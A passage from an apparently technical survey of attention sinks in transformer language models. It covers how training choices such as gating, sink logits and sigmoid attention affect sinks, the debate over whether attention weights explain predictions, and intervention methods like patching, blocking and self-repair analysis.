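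The claim is most plausible for sinks that come from a vision encoder, the network that turns an image into tokens for the language model. The encoder has no causal mask, so each image patch can attend to all the others. In *To Sink or Not to Sink*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) found three to five patches per image with unusually long vectors in LLaVA-7B, an open vision-language model. The language model attended to these patches about seven times as much as to the others. When the researchers converted the tokens into words, without letting them exchange information inside the language model, these patches mostly produced the image's main subject, such as "cat". Given only these patches, the language model did well on questions about simple images as a whole, while giving it only the other patches helped with questions about local detail. This test shows that the model can use the information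 in the sink patches, which a high attention weight alone would not show.

Sun and colleagues dispute a similar reading of vision transformers. They found that massive activations in those models act as the same bias for every image. Both findings could be right if a few coordinates of the vector are constant and the rest vary.

Other image sinks contribute little to the attention output. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, studied ten newer vision-language models and found that an image token becomes a sink when its key points in the same direction as the key of the main text sink. In four models, they removed the part of the image sinks' keys that lies in that direction and left the value vectors alone. Accuracy changed by at most three points, and the lost attention went mostly to the text sink. Before the edit, the image sinks received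 29% to 77% of the attention to the image but contributed only 3% to 16% of the length of the attention output.

Removing image-token sinks changed Gemma-4's predictions much more than those of the other four models. Most of Gemma-4's layers can attend only to a limited stretch of recent text, and the question often comes too late in the prompt to attend to the text sink. In these layers, a few image tokens act as sinks instead, but their value vectors have ordinary length and dominate the attention output.

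## Models trained to need the first token less

The experiments so far intervened on finished models, most of which had already learned to rely on the first token. Changing the training instead lets each model adapt to the change, which avoids the objection that the intervention puts the model in unfamiliar conditions. If a sink forms under one training condition but not another, the condition helps cause it. If the model without a sink predicts text equally well, it did not need one.

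### Longer training texts, stronger sinks

Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, varying the context length. With a context of 128 tokens, almost no attention sinks formed. At longer lengths, sinks were much more common and developed faster during training. Every training step covered the same number of tokens regardless of context length, and validation losses were similar.

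The over-mixing theory predicts this pattern, and Barbero and colleagues suggest that sinks may be a necessary side effect of training capable models on long contexts. Another possible explanation is that a model trained on 128-token contexts benefits less from heads that search for distant material, and those heads may rely most on a sink when the search fails. Similar losses also don't show that the long-context models needed their sinks. Testing that requires a model that is trained on long texts and forms no sink.

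### Which training choices matter

Gu and colleagues included such models in a wider set of experiments, training networks with about 60 million parameters on texts of 2,048 tokens. In their default model, the sink appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000. A lower learning rate delayed and weakened it, even with extra steps to compensate, while batch size made no difference. The sink did not appear when a model trained for the same number of steps on a small amount of repeated data.

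| Training condition | Sink rate, % | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Default (softmax, weight decay 0.1) | 18.18 | 3.73 |
| No weight decay | 15.20 | 3.72 |
| Weight decay 0.5 | 41.08 | 3.80 |
| Weight decay 5 | 0.01 | 5.24 |
| No position codes | 20.35 | 3.81 |
| Sigmoid attention, weights free to sum to any total | 0.44 | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid attention, weights divided by their sum | 30.24 | 3.74 |

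Weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training, strengthened the sink up to a point. At the highest setting the sink vanished, but the model had also learned little, and the absence of a sink is informative only when the loss stays low.

Changing the training texts moved the sink away from position 0. When the first two tokens of every text were random, most of the sink moved to the second, which had a sink rate of 14.08% against 1.98% for the first. When every text had the same token in second or third place, the sink formed there. Training thus seems to favour an early token that carries little information about what follows, which in ordinary text is usually the first token.

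The last two rows of the table strengthen the sigmoid result described earlier. Both models score tokens with the same function, but only the second forces the weights to sum to 1 and has a sink. Gu and colleagues divided the first model's scores by their sum when measuring the sink, but not when running the model. With a billion parameters, the sink rate was 45.11% under softmax and 2.46% under unnormalised sigmoid attention, with losses of 3.07 and 3.10 respectively. The models without a sink read texts of more than 128 tokens and predicted about as well, which counts against the suggestion that long contexts require sinks.

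Two later studies found the same dependence in simpler settings. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) considers a task in which a model must respond only at a trigger token. It proves that a one-layer softmax model must form a strong sink at all other positions to do well on this task. A model with ReLU attention, which can set every weight to zero, learned the task without a sink. In *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026), two-layer models formed more sink heads when their attention weights were positive and normalised. In the same study, heads in a 7-billion-parameter softmax model put a larger share of their attention on a single token than heads in a sigmoid model of the same size. This is indirect evidence about the first token, since the favoured token could be any token in the text.

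### An extra term in the denominator

Sigmoid attention replaces the softmax altogether. A smaller change, which Miller proposed in 2023, adds 1 to the denominator:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{1 + \sum_{m=0}^{i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

The weights now sum to less than 1, as if the prompt contained an extra token with a logit of 0 and a value vector of zero. OpenAI's gpt-oss models replace the 1 with a learned term for each head h:

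$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b_h} + \sum_{m=0}^{i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

The number b_h is called a sink logit. Su and colleagues note that another model, MiMo-V2-Flash, also uses one. *Heads of Security* (2026) explains that gpt-oss discards the sink logit's share of the attention before combining the value vectors and does not renormalise the remaining weights, so a head can take almost nothing from them.

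A learned sink logit makes it easier for a head to give little attention to every token. Suppose a head can read ten tokens, all with a logit of 0. With a fixed extra 1 in the softmax denominator, the tokens still receive 10/11 of the attention, or 91%. To reduce this to about 5%, the head would have to lower all ten logits to −5.2. A sink logit of 5.2 gives the same result with the ten logits still at 0.

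Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, trained matched models with and without a sink logit, three of each at every size. The sink logit lowered the loss by 0.0185 at 10 million parameters, 0.0052 at 124 million and 0.0103 at 350 million. This benefit is small and uncertain, since a reduction of 0.01 lowers perplexity by about 1% and the standard error at the largest size was 0.0084. The models still put attention on the sink logit, and the share grew with model size.

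A sink logit doesn't always replace the first token. In *Affine-Scaled Attention*, Bae, Park and colleagues (2026) found that it reduced attention to the first token in a one-billion-parameter model but left a substantial amount there. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss model still has sinks on BOS, especially in its middle layers. The paper hypothesizes that the model keeps using BOS to add a constant vector to head outputs, which a sink logit cannot do because it has no value vector.

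An experiment by Gu and colleagues makes this explanation doubtful. Their extra learned key took over the whole sink even though its value vector was zero. The results may differ because an extra key gives a different logit for each query, while the sink logit in gpt-oss is one number per head. The first token also has a key, so it still gives a head finer control over when its output is small. Bae and colleagues likewise criticise the sink logit for not depending on the input, although its share of attention does vary with the other logits. Training a model of gpt-oss's size with a full extra key and a zero value vector would help decide between the two explanations.

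### A gate on the head output

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, left the softmax unchanged and multiplied each head's output by a gate:

$$\tilde{o}_i = g_i \odot o_i, \qquad g_i = \sigma(W_g x_i)$$

Here x_i is the running state at position i, rescaled to a standard size, and W_g is a learned matrix for the head. The sigmoid function σ turns each coordinate into a number between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate. When the gate is close to 0, the head adds almost nothing at that position, whichever tokens it attends to.

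The main experiments trained models with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active per token, on 400 billion tokens of text. The gate reduced the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8% and perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761. In one layer, the first token's share fell from 83% to 4%. The gate added 201 million parameters, but adding the same number as extra attention heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953.

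| Gate | Attention to the first token, % | Average gate value | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | – | 6.026 |
| One value per coordinate of each head's output | 4.8 | 0.116 | 5.761 |
| One value per head | 7.3 | 0.172 | 5.792 |
| Same values for all heads | 30.1 | 0.271 | 5.801 |
| On the value vectors, before attention | 29.7 | 0.221 | 5.820 |
| Learned but the same for every input | 36.4 | 0.335 | 5.917 |
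| Restricted to between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1 | 0.653 | 5.900 |

The attention sink nearly disappears only when each head can turn off its output at some positions and not at others. A gate that cannot close below 0.5 leaves the sink almost intact. A gate on the value vectors can shrink a token's value vector, but a head must still attend to such a token to keep its output small. Wang found the same difference in smaller models, where a gate that depended only on the value vector left the sink in place.

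The gated model lost most of its sink even though its attention weights must still sum to 1, a point Bae and colleagues raise as an objection. The result therefore shows that this constraint alone does not produce a sink. Unnormalised sigmoid attention, an extra key with a zero value vector and an output gate all let a head add little to the running state without attending to the first token, and each removed most of the sink with little or no harm to prediction. Normalised sigmoid attention and the half-open gate do not let a head do this, and the sink remained. The simplest explanation is that models need a way for a head to add little, and attending to the first token is one way. This is compatible with the over-mixing theory, since a head that adds little also mixes little information, whichever way it does so.

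The lower perplexity is not evidence that the sink was harming predictions. The gate restricted to values between 0.5 and 1 gave nearly half of the full improvement while the sink remained, and the gate shared by all heads gave 85% of it with 30.1% of attention still on the first token. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the nonlinear step that a gate adds between two linear ones. Rescaling each head's output to a standard size, which is also a nonlinear step, lowered perplexity to 5.847 without a gate.

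Their long-context results need similarly careful interpretation. On RULER, a benchmark of long texts, models trained on up to 32,000 tokens scored 79.50% without the gate and 79.77% with it at that length, so the ungated model's sink made almost no difference to accuracy. Qiu and colleagues then extended both models to 128,000 tokens using YaRN, a method that alters the position codes. At the new length, the ungated model scored 31.65% and the gated one 58.82%. But their scores at 32,000 tokens had also fallen, to 37.94% and 72.88%, so the gated model evidently coped better with the altered position codes. Qiu and colleagues suggest that sinks adapt poorly to such a change, but they acknowledge that they have no rigorous explanation.

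### Where a gated model puts its sink

A model that gives the first token little attention may still have a sink elsewhere. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, Kim, Shin and Park (2026) compared gated and ungated models by replacing one token in a text with EOS, the end-of-sequence marker that often separates documents in training data. They then checked which token received the most attention from the positions that could attend to it.

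| Token tested | How often it was the strongest sink, %, ungated → gated | Attention it received, %, ungated → gated |
|---|---|---|
| First token, no EOS in the text | 58.3 → 17.4 | 13.0 → 1.5 |
| EOS at the start | 93.0 → 70.6 | 20.0 → 3.7 |
| EOS a quarter of the way through | 87.8 → 75.3 | 18.1 → 4.1 |
| EOS halfway through | 91.1 → 88.5 | 19.9 → 5.5 |
| EOS three-quarters of the way through | 95.3 → 99.0 | 23.7 → 8.6 |

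An inserted EOS token usually became the strongest sink in both gated and ungated models, but gating reduced the attention it received by a factor of 2.8 to 5.4. Kim and colleagues conclude that gating weakens the sink but leaves its location largely unchanged. This holds for the texts with EOS, but without EOS, an ordinary first token was the strongest sink in most evaluations of the ungated model and in only 17.4% of evaluations of the gated model. Being a special marker therefore seems to matter more than being first in a gated model. A prompt with EOS between its documents could contain several weak sinks that measuring only position 0 would miss.

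Kim and colleagues also examined how the gate affects learning. During training, each position that attends to the first token contributes a correction to that token's value vector, in proportion to its attention weight. These corrections can add up when many positions attend to the same token. An output gate multiplies each correction by a number below 1. In models of 410 million parameters without a gate, the correction to the first token's value vector was 25.4 times the average for other tokens. With a gate, it was 5.67 times the average. The gated model also had much smaller massive activations, which fits the idea that these corrections help produce them.

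### Low first-token attention and the middle of a document

Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, argue that a model can put no excess attention on the first token and still fail to use information from the middle of a document, because the freed attention may go elsewhere, such as to the last few sentences. They therefore plan to measure both first-token attention and accuracy by position in Kimi K3, which combines gated and linear attention and accepts a million tokens. They set the success criteria in advance but have not yet run the test. Their results so far come from models with about a million parameters, trained on 96-token sequences and run on at most 768 tokens.

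These models had to find the value paired with a given key, and choosing at random among the values in the text would have scored 25%. At 768 tokens, the gated model gave the first token 10.3% of its attention. It scored about 36% when the answer was in the first or last quarter of the text, but 25.7% in the second and 29.8% in the third. Low attention to the first token evidently did not ensure that the model used the middle of the text. Rizwan and colleagues' averages by quarter show that the ungated model favoured late answers more strongly than the gated one, with a gap between the last and first quarters of 15.2 points compared with 0.2, although they state the opposite. The nearly equal RULER scores at 32,000 tokens are better evidence that removing a sink does not necessarily help a model read long texts.

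Changing which predictions were scored during training gave a clearer result. When training scored the ungated model's predictions at every position, the first token received 31.6% of attention. When it scored only the final answer, the share was 4.9%, with almost the same accuracy (33.3% against 32.0%). Rizwan and colleagues conclude that sinks come from having to predict at positions where no token is useful to attend to. This agrees with the need for quiet heads. However, scoring only the answer also gives a model far fewer predictions to learn from, and Gu and colleagues found that sinks form only after effective training.

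### Comparing separately trained models

Models with the same design can differ by chance. In Rizwan and colleagues' three runs of the ungated model, the first token received 8.9%, 40.5% and 45.5% of attention. Adding a gate lowered the average from 31.6% to 26.1%, much less than the difference between runs. Their gates also stayed mostly open, with an average value of 0.686 compared with 0.116 in the large models. A small model with little training may therefore never learn to use the mechanism being tested. Kim and colleagues found that gating had a strong effect at 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters, but most of the other controlled comparisons involve models far smaller than those in everyday use.

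Changing the design also has effects other than removing the sink. A gate, for example, adds parameters and a nonlinear step and alters how the model learns, any of which could cause a difference in accuracy. Heads in one model also have no counterparts in the other, so we cannot use the comparison to determine what the first token was doing in a particular head or on a particular prompt.

Softpick, a variant of softmax whose weights can be zero and need not sum to 1, affects attention much more when a model is trained with it than when it replaces softmax in a finished model. Kim and colleagues substituted it for softmax in a trained model of a billion parameters, keeping the logits and value vectors fixed, and the concentration of attention changed by less than 2%. In models of 340 million parameters, attention on the most-attended tokens was 24 times lower in the model trained with Softpick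 throughout than in the one trained with softmax. In the layers they examined, the first token had the largest logit for 79% to 94% of queries in the softmax model and for fewer than 1% in the Softpick model. Removing the constraint that led to the sink therefore does not remove the sink once training has built it into the queries and keys.

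## Whether attention weights explain predictions

Researchers often display attention weights as a heatmap over a text and treat the darkest words as the reasons for the model's output. In many language models, the first token would be the darkest by far. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) points out that reading heatmaps this way assumes both that the state at each position still represents the token originally there and that attention shows where meaningful information flows. The first assumption holds fully for the first token, because it can attend only to itself. The second fails when that token is a BOS token, which has no information about the prompt to pass on.

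The argument over whether attention explains predictions began before the term "attention sink" existed, with much smaller models.

### A dispute over small classifiers

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied models in which an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, reads a text in both directions and produces a hidden state for each word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these states, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. They argued that if the attention weights explain the prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should give different predictions.

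Jain and Wallace found that attention weights often disagreed with other measures of a word's importance, and that changing the weights often had little effect on the prediction. They compared attention with gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each word. The average rank correlation was between 0.08 and 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. Comparing attention with the effect of deleting words one at a time showed similarly weak agreement. Shuffling the weights often barely changed the output. They then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved a classifier's predicted probabilities by at most 0.01, and found very different weights for many texts. In one negative film review, the model attended strongly to "waste", but made the same prediction when they moved the attention to "was".

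In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set attention weights to zero in trained classifiers, renormalised the rest and checked whether the predicted class changed. Removing the most-attended item usually had more effect than removing a random one, but in 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the class. They also removed items until the class changed, either in order of attention weight or in order of gradient. In every model whose encoder mixes information between words, the gradient order needed fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did.

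Both studies found attention more informative in models that process each word separately. For these models, Jain and Wallace's correlations between attention and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. A recurrent network spreads information between positions, so the hidden state at "waste" may contain information from much of the rest of the review.

*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) replied that a prediction can have more than one explanation, so finding alternative weights does not rule out the original ones as an explanation. It also objected that Jain and Wallace had picked new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them.

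They proposed four tests. The first replaces attention with uniform weights during training. On two news datasets this lowered the F1 score by less than a point, so they set those datasets aside, since attention weights can't explain much if the model does almost as well without learning them. The second retrains the model from different random starting points to measure how much attention varies by chance. The third gives the attention weights to a simpler model that processes each word separately. The fourth trains a whole model to match the original's predictions while attending to different words.

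Models of the fourth kind did exist. On film reviews, one matched the original's F1 score with clearly different attention. But when Wiegreffe and Pinter gave such adversarial weights to the simpler model, it usually did badly:

| Source of the simpler model's weights (F1 score) | Diabetes records | Anaemia records | SST | IMDb reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
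| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights evidently contain information about which words matter for the task, but this doesn't show why the LSTM made a particular prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter draw a similar distinction between a plausible explanation and a faithful one, which describes how the model actually made its prediction. They say the adversarial models should concern anyone who wants a single faithful explanation from attention.

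### What carries over to language models

The finding that changing attention hardly matters does not carry over well to tasks other than single-text classification. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) made the attention of trained models uniform. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.9 points in single-text classification, but by 43 points when the model had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, and by 56 points on questions about news articles. On one translation dataset, the quality score dropped from 31.3 to 1.9.

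Their explanation is that a single-text classifier compares every word with the same learned vector, so its attention works as a gate on each word. In the other tasks, the query also depends on a second text or on what the model has written so far. A language model's queries come from the current position, which makes its attention more like attention in those other tasks. However, the first token acts as a different kind of gate, which controls how much of all the content gets through.

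The classifiers may also have been insensitive to attention weights because their hidden states were similar. Any weighted average of nearly identical states is about the same. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) found that shuffling attention often changed little in an ordinary LSTM but a lot in LSTMs designed to keep their hidden states distinct. In a transformer, an attention head averages value vectors, so its sensitivity to the weights depends on how much those vectors differ.

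Transformer heads can also have alternative weights that produce the same output. Suppose a head reads 1,000 tokens and its value vectors have 128 coordinates. Keeping the head output and the sum of the weights fixed imposes 129 conditions on 1,000 weights, which leaves at least 871 independent ways to adjust the weights slightly without changing the output. *Order in the Court* (2021) mentions a correction by Brunner and colleagues for this problem. As with Jain and Wallace's alternatives, the head's queries and keys may be unable to produce the adjusted weights.

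Words also mix in transformer language models, since after a few layers the state at each later position contains information from other tokens. Serrano and Smith's test is harder to apply to these models. They warn that when the output can be any token in the vocabulary, almost any change might alter the top choice.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports attention weights from a language model that had been told not to use a certain word. In the setting where most failures occurred, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.011 when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when the model obeyed. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. Average attention therefore did not separate successes from failures, although averaging over heads could hide a difference in a few of them.

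### The first token as a test case

Applied to the first token, the tests from this dispute disagree. In the "Raining?" example, the lead of "yes" over "no" starts at −0.60. The table shows how the lead responds to different changes in each token:

| | BOS | "Raining" | "?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Change in lead when the value vector becomes zero | 0 | −0.60 | +0.20 |
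| Change in lead when the weight becomes zero and the rest renormalise | +1.60 | −0.64 | +0.23 |
| Gradient of the lead with respect to the token's logit | −0.32 | +0.54 | −0.22 |

BOS is the most important token by attention weight and by Serrano and Smith's procedure (third row). It ranks second by gradient, and it is irrelevant when importance is measured by the effect of setting its value vector to zero.

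BOS, the darkest square in the heatmap, caused the "no" answer in the sense that the model would have answered "yes" without it. It keeps this head's output small, so the rest of the model, which favors "no", determines the answer. But BOS provides no evidence for "no", so the darkest square doesn't show which part of the prompt supports which answer.

Serrano and Smith renormalised the remaining weights after removing one because the average would otherwise shrink towards zero in a way that did not occur in the classifier's training. But when the first token's value vector is near zero, renormalising can greatly enlarge the head's output, whereas removing the weight without renormalising hardly changes it.

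### Filtering out the sink

The common remedy is to delete the first token from the map and renormalise the remaining weights. There are good reasons to treat the token separately. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, measured how average attention declines with distance. In Llama-3.2-1B it fell steadily at first, but at 100 tokens it jumped to 3.7 times its level at five tokens. Their samples at that distance included the first token, so they excluded that distance from their analysis.

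Deleting the first token also discards information about how strongly each head acts. Suppose head A gives the first token 0.96 of its attention and two content tokens 0.03 and 0.01, while head B gives them 0.20, 0.20 and 0.60. After the first token is deleted and the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to 100%, head A gives the content tokens 75% and 25%, and head B gives them 25% and 75%. The two heads now look equally important, although B originally gave the content tokens 20 times as much attention. Averaging the rescaled weights gives each content token 50%. Averaging the original weights before deleting the first token and rescaling gives 27% and 73%, because head B then counts for more.

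*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar filter in training. Direct preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other, and it weights every token in a response equally. Huang and colleagues instead ask the model which response is better, then weight each token by the attention it receives from the verdict in the last layer, averaged over heads.

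In one version of Llama 3 8B, the first token of a response received 12.55% of this attention and the second 3.35%. Since responses usually begin with stock phrases, Huang and colleagues reset the first token's weight to the average, 1/n for a response of n tokens, and rescale the others:

$$a_t \leftarrow a_t\,\frac{1-\frac{1}{n}}{\sum_{q=2}^{n} a_q} \qquad \text{for } t \ge 2$$

This token is the first in a response, not the one at position 0 of the prompt. An earlier step keeps only the attention to the responses, which discards attention to position 0. The method also normalises each response separately, so a response's training weights are the same whether it received 60% of the attention or 6%, as long as its tokens divide that attention in the same proportions.

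The loss may not matter when attention is used to decide which words to emphasise in training. Models trained this way scored up to 4% higher on the AlpacaEval benchmark than models trained with SimPO, a strong existing method. Like Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with the simpler model, this result shows that attention can be a useful guide to important words, but not that those words determined the verdict.

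Filtering is also harmless for comparing how one head at one position divides its attention between content tokens. For comparisons between heads, positions or prompts, a map should also report the total weight on content, 1 − α_i0. Zhu and colleagues mention methods that save computation by skipping heads dominated by the sink, and a filtered map would omit the information these methods use.

### Adding attention to function words

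Dangal and Shakya tested whether moving attention improves predictions. They suspected that function words, which they defined as articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, pass context along a text from one to the next.

Some of their evidence supports this for the model OPT-1.3B. At 16 of 21 distances, replacing prepositions with line breaks lowered the probability of a later target word more than replacing the same number of content words did. In Llama-3.2-1B, this happened at none of the 21 distances.

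They then added a constant δ to the attention logit of every function word, in all heads and layers, trying values of δ up to 2. At δ = 2, average attention to function words five tokens back rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B, from 0.0113 to 0.0131, and by 24% in Llama-3.2-1B, from 0.0112 to 0.0139. The effects on prediction were small or inconsistent:

| Model | Random seeds | Effect on prediction |
|---|---|---|
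| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant improvement (at most 0.33 points) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant improvement |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 | Worse, by up to 5.03 points |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | Better by 1.6 points on average at 10–30 tokens, worse by 0.3 at 40–90 |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes a model's behavior rather than determining how well it predicts. They think function words help through the information in their states, and cite as evidence that adding commas at clause boundaries worked better than adding random content words. In GPT-2, however, both additions lowered the probability of a target word 80 tokens away, the commas by 0.007 and the random words by 0.029. The evidence from Llama-3.2-3B is stronger. With the target word 50 tokens away, commas moved it up 3,294 places in the model's ranking, and random words moved it up 280. The random words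 also went into random positions, so placement may explain some of the difference.

They acknowledge two important limits. First, the Llama results come from only two seeds each, and they call the harm in the larger model preliminary. The largest harm came from the weak setting δ = 0.1, which raises the odds of attending to function words by only about 10%, so it may be noise. Second, they confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens. At 40 to 90 tokens, where prediction didn't improve, the attention sink might have absorbed the bias. OPT-1.3B's gains were at short distances, closer to where they had checked.

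Even the check at five tokens is hard to interpret. Setting δ to 2 multiplies the odds of attending to function words by 7.4 in each head, so a rise of 16% to 24% is surprisingly small. The starting values are close to the averages for all tokens at that distance (0.0113 and 0.0110), so the check may have included tokens that the bias was drawing attention away from.

The bias also changes the first token's weight. Suppose a head gives the first token 98% of its attention, function words 1% and other words 1%. At δ = 2, function words still receive only 6.9%, and the first token's weight falls to 92.1%. The total weight on tokens after the first rises from 2% to 7.9%, so a nearly inactive head becomes almost four times as active. The harm from making such heads more active could offset any benefit from attending to function words. Lowering the logits of all tokens after the first by just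 enough to keep the first token's weight constant would separate the two effects.

Dangal and Shakya also report that the decline of attention with distance does not predict retrieval. Each prompt stated four facts about people with invented names, and the model had to rank the right name above the other three. With the fact 80 tokens back, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84.0% of trials and Llama-3.2-1B in 58.5%. Attention at that distance had declined by 82% in OPT and 90% in Llama, so the difference in accuracy matches what the attention curves predict, although Dangal and Shakya describe it as the opposite. Better evidence for their view is that both models became more accurate as the distance grew from 10 to 80 tokens, while average attention at those distances fell. The spacing between facts also changed, so distance may not be the only cause.

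Other interventions on attention clearly change answers, as ZeroTuning did on SST-2. In their Pythia experiments, Baherwani and colleagues also copied the attention patterns of the 16 most influential heads together into the earlier checkpoint, and this recovered most of the later checkpoint's performance. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers, which required some heads to attend to the previous token and others to find the number to copy.

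These experiments gave particular heads patterns that suited the task, whereas Dangal and Shakya pushed every head towards the same kinds of words. Their result is evidence against that bias and against drawing strong conclusions from average attention, but it does not show that attention has no causal effect.

### Methods that give better evidence

**Activation patching** copies an internal value from a run on one prompt into a run on another. If the prompts differ in a single fact, the change in the output measures how much of that difference passes through the patched component. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) found that in the first layer of a ten-layer model, patching a corrupted position had about 20 times the effect of patching a clean one. In pretrained models, corrupted positions also mattered most in the early layers, but clean positions mattered more in later layers. Important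 information can therefore move between positions, which a map of one layer doesn't show.

Patching the state of a BOS token changes nothing because the state is the same in both runs, so the lack of effect does not mean that the token is unimportant. Patching the attention weights or the output of a head that attends to the token can still reveal effects of the gate, since the first token's weight may differ between the prompts.

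**Blocking attention** between two positions sets the attention logit to minus infinity, so one position can't attend directly to the other. This measures how much the prediction depends on that direct route, including the effect of redistributing the freed attention to other tokens. For the first token, blocking is the same as rescaling with γ = 0 and, like removing the token, risks putting the model in unfamiliar conditions.

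Content tokens are easier to block. Suppose a head gives the first token 0.8 of its attention and two content tokens 0.1 each. If one content token is blocked, the remaining weights become 0.889 and 0.111, so 89% of the freed attention goes to the first token. When the first token's value vector is short, the output changes almost as if the blocked token had contributed nothing.

**Zeroing a value vector** removes what a token adds to a head's output and leaves the head's attention weights unchanged. For the first token, this tests the constant vector it adds but misses its effect as a gate. Comparing the result with that of blocking the token helps separate the two effects. In the "Raining?" example, only blocking BOS changes the lead, so the whole effect comes from the gate.

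Gradient attribution estimates importance from how the output responds to small changes. *Order in the Court* notes that Bastings and Filippova asked in 2020 why researchers worry about whether attention is faithful when such measures already exist. But gradients depend on which quantities are allowed to vary. Jain and Wallace held attention fixed when they computed theirs, which would leave out the first token's gate, just as Clark and colleagues' calculation for BERT left out the separator's. A gradient with respect to the first token's attention logit includes the gate, but it is very small when the attention weight is close to 1. Adding up the gradients while gradually lowering the logit recovers the full effect of blocking, although the model then passes through the same unfamiliar states.

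### Compensation by later layers

A small effect from any of these interventions can be misleading, because later layers may compensate for the change. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one attention layer was disabled, another compensated, even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. In the controlled model of *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, disabling four, six or all eight heads in one layer left average accuracy close to normal.

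Blocking the first token in one layer can have the same problem, because later layers can still attend to the token and its state is unchanged. Blocking it in every layer prevents this but disturbs the model much more. Patching and zeroing also measure the effect that remains after later layers have responded. Gradients include the later layers' response to a tiny change, which may differ from their response to a removal.

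Some of the compensation for removing a head's output comes from the rescaling of the running state before the final prediction. If the removal makes the state shorter, the rescaling enlarges what remains. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) estimates that, on the tokens where a head has the largest effects, this can offset around 30% of its direct effect on average.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they measured to rescaling. The figures don't necessarily conflict, because they are shares of different quantities. Ahmad and colleagues also replaced a signal with its opposite, which may not shorten the state as removing a head would.

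They studied four models that judged statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They moved those neurons from their normal value (λ = 1) through a neutral point (λ = 0) to the value for the opposite verdict (λ = −1). The contribution E of a later component followed a nearly straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma_r \lambda$$

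Here "own" is what the component contributes at the neutral point, and the slope γ_r (unrelated to the rescaling factor γ) is its response to the main signal. The researchers tested 81 later components, of which 52 had a reliably negative slope and 16 a reliably positive one. A component with a negative slope opposes the main signal even in the unedited model. Weakening the signal also weakens this opposition, which looks like a repair although no backup has switched on. In Gemma-2-9B, one neuron's contribution to the right verdict went from −2.1 to +3.9 as the researchers weakened and reversed the signal. The evidence comes mainly from this one task, in which the answer is a single word.

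Ahmad and colleagues also show that common ways of disabling a component change its signal by different amounts. Replacing the component's value with v is equivalent to setting

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

where m is the midpoint between its values on the true and false versions of a statement, and Δ is the difference. A BOS token's state is the same in both versions, so Δ is zero and the formula is undefined. Zeroing that state therefore can't measure the loss of a signal that distinguishes the prompts. It takes away a constant that the rest of the model has always had. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that a model can do without the variation in its massive activations but not without the activations themselves.

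One can estimate how much later components compensate for an intervention by repeating it with those components held at their original values. The difference between the two results is the effect of the later components' response. For the first token, this comparison is most informative when the intervention is moderate, because after a complete removal the later components may be malfunctioning as well as compensating.

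### Claims that an attention map supports

An attention map shows exactly how one head at one position weights the tokens. If the first token's weight is 0.8, the content tokens share the remaining 0.2, and their weighted average value vector enters the head output at a fifth of its full size. If two content tokens have weights of 0.12 and 0.04, the head multiplies the first one's value vector by a factor three times as large. Whether the token with the larger weight contributes more also depends on the lengths and directions of the vectors, which norm-based analysis and its successors take into account.

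An attention map alone doesn't show that a heavily attended word caused the answer, or that the model ignored a word with little attention. Another head may have attended to that word, or an earlier layer may have copied its information to a different position. For the same reason, a map of the last layer can't show which words of the prompt the model used.

A large attention weight on the first token does not show that the token holds relevant information, or that it is dispensable. If the token's value vector is also short, the head is probably adding little at the position attending to it. Calling the head inactive would require checking its output at other positions and on other kinds of text.

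An intervention supports a causal claim about a specific change, such as "blocking attention from the last position to this document in these heads lowered the probability of this answer by 20 points on these prompts". If the change involves the first token, the claim should specify whether the intervention changed the token's attention weight, its value vector or both, and where any freed attention went.
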